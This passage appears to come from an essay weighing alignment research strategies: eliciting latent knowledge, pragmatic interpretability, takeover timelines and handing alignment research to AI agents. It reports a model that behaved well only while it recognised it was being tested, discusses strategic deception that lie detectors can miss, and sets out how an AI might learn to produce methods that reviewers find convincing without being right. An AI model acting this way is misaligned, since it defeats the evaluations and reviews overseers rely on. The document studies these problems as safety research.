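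But testing on paper is much better at rejecting a method than at estimating how well it would work, since a method can be rejected if it fails for one possible AI. The comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems is strongest here. The argument about weak models has also become less persuasive, because models now recognise tests without saying so, and experimenters can study this directly.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. These forecasts provide a rough check on ARC's optimism. He and his colleagues were also optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

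Nobody had solved the problem by the end of 2022, and the prize contest had produced no method that reliably ruled out the human simulator. ARC has since turned to explaining networks from their weights, which Christiano says it can't yet do even for the simplest networks.

A 25 per cent forecast is supposed to fail three times out of four, so the lack of major progress in the first year doesn't show that Christiano was wrong. The years since then are slightly better evidence about the other forecast. Suppose that, if a solution were possible, researchers would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding it by now. Someone who started at 50 per cent should then have dropped to

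(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

If they would have had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the figure is still about 47 per cent. The lower chance may be more realistic, because few people worked on the problem and ARC itself switched to a different approach.

### Requiring progress on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes a more sceptical view of long theoretical projects. Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend choosing a goal that would help AGI go well, then finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. Success at the task should convince the researchers that they are closer to the goal.

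The team learned this partly from sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to make these tools reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned much more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes, where it had expected sparse autoencoders to do better on new kinds of data.

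One cited example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers learned something important by crudely translating one concept, without any general theory.

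This suggests that translation can be useful before the whole problem is solved. But the researchers already had the concept of a test and suspected that the model was using it. Practical tasks usually need a known answer, so they are poor measures of progress on concepts people lack. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

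Some researchers usually advise waiting for more capable models when the available tasks are very limited. Christiano and colleagues wanted to start early because they feared that waiting might use up most of the time left. The disagreement is largely about how soon good experiments will become possible and how long people will then have to use them.

Google DeepMind's researchers also hold work on toy models to a higher standard, because its results may not carry over to advanced AI. That standard would apply to a test of translation in the Game of Life. I think such a test would still be worth running, because no experiment on a large language model has involved a real mismatch, and a method that failed the test would be hard to trust anywhere else.

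A critic of the pragmatic approach objected that nobody can predict how a major discovery will be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have explained in advance what mechanics would do for the world. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both can be right. Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. One more person might therefore make a bigger difference to the theory of abstraction, but only if progress on that theory is possible.

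### If there is little time left

In November 2026 Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), he put the risk at 10 per cent within one year, and near 50 per cent within three years if AI labs take no proactive steps.

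A deadline like this lowers the chance that new research will succeed in time. It also leaves less time to replace existing methods if they fail, which makes having an alternative ready more valuable. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly a project can produce something usable. Wentworth would change his strategy only if he expected to have less than about 18 to 24 months, the time he allows for assembling the best plan he can from what people already understand. He thinks someone should ideally always be working on such a plan, in case time runs out. Christiano's three-year period is longer than Wentworth's limit, but a takeover within one year would leave too little time even for that plan.

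Christiano argues for preparing now because he expects people to have little attention for new ideas during a crisis. If existing methods broke down, efforts to slow AI development would probably delay it by months or years, but people would be busy with immediate threats during that time. He also thinks researchers already know enough about future AI to start, since his 2016 description of advanced AI still seems to him to fit the systems of 2026 well.

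### Handing the research to AI

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If timelines are short, the main hope is that AIs will do much of the work of finding a solution while they are rapidly improving.

AI agents are already good at some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 during an Anthropic fellowship. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never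 seen.

Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests the agents needed little guidance on problems like these.

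Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK, where people have to judge the work and can miss an AI's mistakes. The difficulty with the reporter then also arises in the research itself. An AI rewarded whenever reviewers accept its method for finding a translation may learn to produce methods that reviewers find convincing.

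Better reviewers would help only if they understood the problem. Wentworth compares people who delegate alignment research to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. A more skilled expert wouldn't help this client much. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says that alignment researchers commonly disagree about whether approaches like ELK address the right parts of the problem. Two honest reviewers might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same work.

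People can avoid some of this difficulty by giving AI the parts of the research that have checkable answers. ARC's numerical predictions are one example, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. AI agents could also compete to recover the translation in an artificial world where the correct one is known, so nobody would have to judge their arguments. People would still have to decide whether success there applied to a real AI. Research done now could help them decide, which is one of the stronger reasons to do it before AIs take over most of the work.

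AI research assistants may also advance capabilities more than alignment, as the post on OpenAI's plan warns. Research on translation might do the same, since a tool that revealed what a network had inferred would help developers find and correct its mistakes. The direct effect on capabilities could be small, because a solution in ARC's sense only has to add honest answers while leaving the predictor's performance about the same. But such a solution might still encourage companies to deploy powerful systems sooner.

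### What should change the estimate

The most informative experiments would use cases where tampering fools an observer but the experimenter knows the truth. If reporters trained in the ordinary way kept answering correctly as models became more capable, even when some training labels were wrong, translation would probably emerge by default and more research would add little. If they increasingly gave the observer's mistaken answer, the research would be worth more.

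A solution would look more likely if a method found the known translation across an artificial mismatch and then did better than simple probes on a large language model. A complete explanation of ARC's small AlgoZoo networks would also make a solution look more likely, especially if the method scaled as well as training does. ARC is prepared to abandon methods that don't scale that well. If ARC still had no good small examples after another year, its approach should look less promising, but this would be weaker evidence against natural abstractions or practical work on reading activations.

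Evidence about other safeguards matters just as much. A translation would add less if monitoring and restrictions kept much more capable systems safe, and more if investigators found that an AI had caused serious harm through something it had worked out that its overseers could not check.
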